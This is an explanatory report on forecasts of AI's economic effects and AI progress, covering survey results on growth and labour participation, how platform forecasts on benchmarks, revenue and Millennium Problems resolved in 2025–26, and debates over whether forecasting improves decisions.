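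Participants also estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match. On average, economists gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. Superforecasters gave 45% to slow and 13% to rapid, and the public gave 41% to slow and 18% to rapid.

The table shows each group's median forecasts for the United States. Growth is the economy's average yearly growth over five years. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in early 2025. In each cell, the first figure is the overall forecast and the second assumes rapid AI progress.

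| Group | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61% / 59% | 58% / 55% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61% / 60% | 60% / 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62% / 59% | 58% / 55% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62% / 61% | 60% / 58% |

All four groups' overall growth forecasts for 2025–29 are close to the recent average of 2.4%. Even if AI progresses rapidly, no group's median forecast is near the 30% annual growth that some researchers have discussed. The economists most often explained their forecasts by saying that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity and personal computers did. They also cited an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

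The study records the economists' forecasts for each scenario and the probabilities they gave those scenarios, so readers can substitute their own probabilities. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0% with slow AI progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid. Weighted by the economists' probabilities, these average 2.47%, almost exactly their overall forecast. A planner who thinks economists are far too sceptical about AI might instead put the chances at 10%, 40% and 50%. Expected growth would then be 2.9%, so more than tripling the chance of rapid progress adds only about 0.4 percentage points.

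Small differences in growth do add up. At 2.5% a year an economy takes 28 years to double, and at 3.5% it takes 20.

Karger and colleagues report that economists expected labor force participation in 2050 to be 59.2% after slow AI progress and 55% after rapid progress. That gap of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people in today's adult population of 270 million, which they round to 10 million jobs lost to AI. They caution that worlds with fast and slow AI progress probably differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of AI progress, just as the forecasts for an AI pause didn't isolate the effect of a pause.

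Labor force participation also misses some job losses, because a laid-off worker who looks for another job still counts as participating. Someone setting up a support fund would also need the study's unemployment forecasts. The economists' median forecast for the 2030 unemployment rate was 5% overall and 6% with rapid AI progress.

### What the economists disagree about

Participants gave a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile for their overall and rapid-scenario forecasts. Karger and colleagues used these to build pooled distributions and to divide the variance into four parts. Growth forecasts can vary because expected growth differs between scenarios or because many outcomes are possible within a scenario. Each kind of variation can come from a single economist's uncertainty or from disagreement between economists.

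| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about outcomes within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
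| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Economists' disagreement about AI's economic effects accounts for 16.1% of the variance in their forecasts of growth in 2030, and their disagreement about AI progress accounts for 0.3%. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025, that forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI would improve.

The last two rows show how much a milestone question could contribute to a growth forecast. If economists knew for certain whether rapid progress would arrive by 2030, the variance of their forecast would fall by about 5% on average, equivalent to a fall in the standard deviation from 1.49 percentage points to about 1.46. If they learned that rapid progress was coming, the standard deviation would instead rise to 1.98, because they are much less sure how machines that outperform people at most tasks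 would affect the economy than how modest improvements in AI would.

### How far the result can be trusted

The finding depends partly on how Karger and colleagues grouped the scenarios. They asked for full ranges only for the overall and rapid forecasts, so they had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, and any difference between those two counts as uncertainty about economic effects. A rough calculation, using the economists' median growth forecasts in place of averages, suggests that this matters little. Differences between scenarios account for 5.1% of the variance for 2030 with two categories, which matches the published figure, and about 8.5% with three.

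A more serious problem is that each scenario bundles several abilities, from research and programming to robotics, so two economists who accept the rapid scenario may imagine different AI systems. One might imagine excellent software and clumsy robots, and the other might imagine that both are excellent. If their growth forecasts differed, this would count as a disagreement about economics even though it was partly about AI. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small, because the written explanations suggest that people who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks than in robotics.

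The 2050 forecasts are even harder to interpret because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, and participants had to imagine the next 20 years for themselves. An economist who expected progress to stall after 2030 and one who expected it to accelerate could give the same probabilities for the scenarios and very different forecasts for 2050. The method would again record this as disagreement about effects, which may explain part of the 39.7% for participation in 2050. The claim that economists agree about AI progress is therefore much better supported for 2030 than for 2050.

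The treatment of extreme forecasts could also understate the importance of AI progress. Karger and colleagues fitted bell curves to the growth forecasts, which give extreme outcomes little probability, and capped growth at 10%. In the rapid-progress scenario, the AI experts' pooled forecasts put at least a 10% chance on growth at the cap, for both 2030 and 2050. If some of them expected growth far above 10%, the calculation would understate how much the rapid scenario differs from the others. The researchers also excluded 11% to 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, because the answers were inconsistent.

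Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include people with the most extreme views on AI progress. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards past growth rates.

### What the medians hide

The median forecast for a rapid-progress world is 55% participation in 2050, but the economists' pooled distribution for that world runs from about 45% at the 10th percentile to about 65% at the 90th. It gives roughly a one-in-seven chance that participation will fall below 45%. In today's population, the difference between 55% and 45% is 27 million people.

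A median can hide a minority's alarm. If four economists were sure participation would be 58% and one was sure it would be 40%, the median would be 58%, but the pooled distribution would show a 20% chance of 40%. Pooling is not always more accurate, though, because combining well-calibrated forecasts this way tends to produce too wide a distribution. Karger and colleagues use medians for their main results and treat the pooled distributions as a record of disagreement. A government that cared mostly about extreme losses would want to see both.

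The panel's survey of June and July 2026 shows the same difference within a typical expert's own forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected growth of 5% a year in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, but gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%, which would double an economy in about seven years.

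None of the growth and employment forecasts for 2030 or 2050 can be checked yet. Some short-term forecasts of AI's abilities can, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts, superforecasters and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. That finding does not test the economic forecasts, because a forecaster could be wrong about AI and right about how economies absorb technology, or the reverse.

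It does give a reason to raise the probability of the rapid scenario. LEAP panelists surveyed in February 2026 had already given that scenario a higher chance than the participants in the economists' study, but their economic forecasts were much the same. This fits the reweighting example above, in which a much higher chance of rapid progress had a modest effect on expected growth. The effect would be larger if the economists had also underestimated how much rapid progress would raise growth.

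### Linking forecasts to policies

The study also asked participants how six possible US policies would affect growth and participation. They had to consider each policy in isolation and ignore the political conditions that might lead to its adoption. This instruction addresses the problem with the pause forecast, in which the AI model treated the law as evidence that a shock had occurred. The answers are therefore estimates of each policy's effects, which is what the labour ministry needs.

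One policy would offer displaced workers up to $25,000 a year in retraining and other support for up to two years. The median economist expected it to raise participation in 2030 by 0.5 percentage points, or about 1.35 million people at today's population, and by one percentage point if AI progress was rapid. A ministry could compare these estimates with the cost of a similar programme, but the result would depend on the scenario. The larger estimate is less certain because some economists warned that, with rapid progress, machines might take over work faster than people could retrain.

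The forecasts did not determine which policies the economists supported. They expected a federal job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, but only 14% favoured it. Their median forecast was that expanded unemployment insurance would have no effect on growth or participation, yet 62% favoured it, some because they thought it would make society more stable. Retraining was the most popular policy, favoured by 72%. A policy's cost, its fairness and its effect on people who never leave the labour force also matter to such choices, and growth and participation do not measure them.

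The job guarantee had the support of 57% of the public, about four times the share among economists, although the two groups' overall forecasts of growth and participation differed by only a point or two. Most of the gap in support must come from something other than these forecasts, such as what they think a government owes people without work. Karger and colleagues asked about support only once, without specifying a scenario, so the study cannot show which policies the economists would abandon or adopt if they expected rapid AI progress.

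## How AI questions on forecasting platforms turned out, and who used them

Many AI forecasts for 2025 have resolved and some for 2026 are close to resolving, but forecasts of growth and employment in 2030 will not resolve for years. On both yes/no and numeric questions, forecasters mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The numeric answers also show how far off they were. There is much less evidence that either kind of forecast led anyone to a better decision.

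### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, invited its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. AI Digest scored the answers with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The 421 forecasters were not typical of the public or of researchers. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, while the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave 2047.

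| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
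| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exact for FrontierMath and RE-Bench, although some forecasters had seen newer scores than those in the table. For Cybench, it was 20 percentage points too low. Many forecasters had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, so part of the error came from misjudging what companies would report.

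Revenue was the biggest surprise, and because forecasters predicted a number, we can trace the sources of the error. The survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion, and it then grew 4.8-fold. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure explains about 40% of the $14.4 billion error, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

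A yes/no question about whether revenue would pass $16 billion would have shown none of this, because the median forecaster would have said 50% and received a Brier score of 0.25 whether revenue reached $17 billion or $30 billion.

The survey also had yes/no questions on whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models are in several areas during the year. The median forecast was 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always forecasting 50%. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters by. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category.

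Epoch AI could explain why forecasters missed on the weapons question only because some of them had written down their reasons. They had doubted that a model could give much help to people with only basic training. The "yes" answer to the question did not show how much more likely an attack had become, which a health agency would need to know before deciding how much medicine to stockpile.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, used the errors in numeric predictions to revise a whole scenario. They estimated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario. Overall, progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July 2026. The scenario has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for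 an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff.

Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, though they consider this a worse measure. Either figure is more useful to a planner than being told only that the scenario was wrong.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. When LEAP opened its spring survey on 20 April 2026, the highest result was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3 hours and 6 minutes.

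After 18 days, the record had risen 84% as much as the median expert expected it to rise in more than eight months. The median forecast implies that task length would double about every seven months, while Trout and colleagues, who studied insurance for AI agents, estimated that it had recently been doubling about every four. The forecast therefore shows that the experts expected progress to slow, which a yes/no question about a three-hour task might not have revealed.

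Todd, who is on the panel, also found that most of the forecasts he checked were too low. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists had. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

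The AI Digest forecasters were nearly exact about FrontierMath, so the choice of forecasters can matter as much as the form of the question. But within that group, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

Todd could also learn from the size of his misses. He had placed many forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He had also measured gains in percentage points, although going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. He corrected both habits by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

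Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment. A labour ministry would therefore have done better to use employment forecasts than to make its own estimate from forecasts of AI's abilities.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, produced an earlier set of forecasts. Its participants forecast near-term AI progress as well as distant catastrophes, and the first AI results came due by 2025. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) concludes that all the participants were wrong. The tournament's question about advanced AI is hard to compare with others. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, its criteria were stricter than those of Metaculus' "weak" AGI question and looser than those of its "strong" one.

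### A Millennium Problem in 2026

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving another that year.

On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. An internal AI system produced the proof, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which includes a computer-checkable version. Quanta Magazine also reported the problem solved, in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

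A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Problem, about how prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

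The 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. One bad score is weak evidence, but many other forecasts about AI erred in the same direction.

Other forecasts of this milestone took different forms. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. A Metaculus question (2024) asks when an AI working independently will solve a Millennium Problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. At one point, its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. Another Metaculus question, by the user isinlor (2020), asks whether AI will solve the next Millennium Problem to be solved, but not when. The forecast stood at 38% in late 2025.

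LEAP's panel gave the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that "solved" means the Clay Institute has accepted the solution. Clay's rules require a published solution, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication, so the answer could be no even if AI had found a correct solution by the deadline.

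Mayland saw that these rules almost excluded a yes by the end of 2027 and answered 2%. AI solved the problem 15 months before that deadline, but the question will still resolve no, and he will get a nearly perfect score of 0.0004. Todd describes his own 7% for the end of 2027 as badly wrong. If that was his answer to the panel's question, it will also score very well. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave about 20% for 2030, and how well those forecasts score now depends partly on how soon a journal publishes the proof.

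### What the milestone revealed about the effects

The solution of one Millennium Problem gave people information about others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a report that real-money markets had put the chance of resolving P versus NP before 2028 at 5%. P versus NP is the Millennium Problem about whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the price was above 50%. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low but the new one is an overreaction.

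The Riemann result also alarmed some people who worry about AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. He considered the proof an early warning because he thought AI could no longer be solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He expects the same methods to work on anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself. He is inferring a much larger development from one event, and the question about that event did not cover the chance that the larger one would follow.

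Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics, but the milestone question would have resolved the same way if AI had produced one spectacular proof and nothing else. A forecast of how many listed problems AI would solve in a year would have distinguished these outcomes, and the difference might matter a great deal to a university deciding how many mathematicians to train.

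Date forecasts can show the size of a surprise in years. Just before the Riemann proof, Metaculus forecast it for 2035, down from the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't update often, so their real expectation was probably earlier, though still far from 2026. But like a yes/no forecast, a date forecast does not measure the proof's effects.

A good forecast of AI's benchmark performance can still mislead a company deciding how many engineers to hire, because benchmark performance can differ greatly from performance at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths implied by benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark lengths were 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times those at Google.

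In these cases, forecasters learned more from numeric misses than from yes/no misses, because they could see the size of the error and often trace its cause. They would have learned still more from full distributions. Epoch AI's table contains only medians, so readers cannot tell whether $30 billion in revenue was within the typical forecaster's range. Todd gave ranges for his formal forecasts, so he could report that three outcomes fell inside them and two were far above.

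### Whether anyone used the forecasts

Platforms offer AI questions in all the forms described so far, but people do not always choose the ones most useful for decisions. About 1,900 people had forecast when the first general AI system would arrive in a Metaculus question, compared with 17 for when a Millennium Problem would be solved. An early Metaculus tournament on AI progress included questions about how many papers on language processing would appear online over nine years, what share of US GDP would come from software and information services, and how much computing power a dollar would buy.

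Those three questions all have numeric answers, and *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* uses them as examples of questions not closely tied to any decision. By contrast, someone deciding whether to found a company could compare the distribution of founders' earnings with the salary they would give up. The essay suggests asking whether particular AI safety projects will succeed, but says these questions might work less well on a forecasting platform. It also notes that platforms publish forecasts separately from the reports that decision-makers read.

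Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because the forecasts aren't linked to decisions. They recommend conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would differ under different investment or diplomatic policies. They also suggest choosing in advance observable events that would lead a government to reconsider its plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. Yes/no milestones would suit this purpose well, because the government would only need to know whether the event had happened.

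In 2026 some experienced forecasters argued that the field had little to show for its funding. One, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and urged them to stop funding it. He could name laws passed and lives saved through other causes, but no important decision that forecasts had clearly improved. If forecasts were useful, he argued, more of the money would go to teams answering important questions and less to platforms and tools.

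A former policy adviser at the UK Treasury, who now runs forecasting workshops for governments, complained instead that officials often do not know which risks to ask about, and that a minister's staff may remove a percentage from a briefing because it seems too technical. He had worked with ministers who could not read a graph properly. If he is right, a full distribution would be even less likely to reach the minister than a single probability. He thinks numbers are most useful when two people in a meeting discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart, and a yes/no question is enough to show them that.

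Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, defends the field but shares some of these concerns. He says the institute's work has informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards, and has reached senior US national security officials and government agencies in the US and UK. Most of the details are confidential. His clearest public example is the 2022 tournament, whose participants predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks. The prediction contributed to the funder Coefficient Giving's decision to offer grants for better benchmarks.

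Rosenberg compares forecasting research to public data projects and think tanks, whose influence is spread across many readers and hard to trace. AI timelines affect which careers people choose, and governments may soon spend billions on AI's economic effects, so it would be useful to know whether economists or AI researchers have better forecasting records. He acknowledges that typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and that his institute is still working out whose forecasts people should trust. He thinks conditional policy forecasts are often the most helpful kind for decision-makers.

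This defence is reasonable for research that aims to inform the public, but it is weak evidence that forecasts improve decisions. Rosenberg runs the organization whose influence is in question, and outsiders cannot check the confidential cases. The benchmark example shows that a forecast influenced a funder, but not that the funder would have made a worse choice without it. A researcher who helps run a forecasting platform for social scientists said she knew of no randomized trial on the subject and was working on one.

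### Cheap AI forecasts

Organizations once had good reason to ask only one yes/no question, because a team of superforecasters would, according to Alexander, cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. AI forecasters now roughly match the best humans on ordinary questions and can answer questions about ten thresholds nearly as easily as one.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of superforecasters. In July 2026 the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically level with the superforecasters overall and ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment.

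Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so competes with these systems, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that some of the platform questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, can be settled from databases. AI systems may also be copying market prices. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts it was given in its instructions.

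ForecastBench has also tested only yes/no questions. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, most of the company's clients need a distribution or probabilities for several options, along with the reasons behind them. A client might also need help choosing the question, and in the company's trials AI wrote questions that had ambiguous criteria or relied on data that did not exist. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about quantiles, the points that divide up a distribution, in autumn 2026.

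A tournament that Metaculus held between January and April 2026 compared a team of AI forecasters with ten professionals on 99 questions, including forms other than yes/no. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy and negative scores mean the professionals were more accurate, the AI team scored −1.25, compared with −20.03 a year earlier. The 2026 difference was not statistically significant. The AI team scored −2.5 on 63 yes/no questions, −5.0 on nine multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on 21 numeric questions. The samples are small, but they give no sign that AI forecasters are worse at numeric questions than at yes/no questions.

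Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to ask about only one threshold, though forecasts about AI itself may still be inaccurate. Alexander notes that both AI and human forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. When Claude was asked whether the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within a 40-day window, it gave a probability of 0.05% and dismissed anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated, but the proof came within that window. Asking about more thresholds would not have corrected such an error.

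### Few outcomes and selected questions

The resolved AI questions are too few and too closely related to show who is good at forecasting AI. Telling a good forecaster from a slightly worse one takes hundreds of independent questions. AI Digest's survey had 11 questions, one of which never resolved. Five were about benchmarks whose scores tend to rise together, so one unexpectedly good generation of models could make forecasts on all five too low.

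Question writers also choose which topics forecasters are tested on. AI Digest's survey reflected the concerns of people who expect AI to speed up its own development, and nearly half its questions were about benchmarks related to that. Benchmarks are convenient subjects because someone publishes the scores, whereas few organizations measure how much harm a cyberattack would have done without AI. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with strong records on AI's abilities have done much worse on politics, geopolitics and culture, which increasingly affect how AI develops. A good score on benchmark questions might therefore be a poor guide to how well someone forecasts job losses.

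The forecaster's dilemma also distorts the record. The 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem became famous because the event happened, and few people will remember the AI milestones that received 5% forecasts and didn't happen.

The platforms' records also cannot show whether a decision-maker would have done better with a distribution than with a yes/no probability. Testing this would require two groups to make the same decision with different forecasts, and a way to measure each group's losses. Weather services can at least estimate such losses from thousands of past forecasts and the cost of gritting a road. For AI, even organizations that say they used forecasts have rarely published what they decided, what it cost or what they would have done without them.
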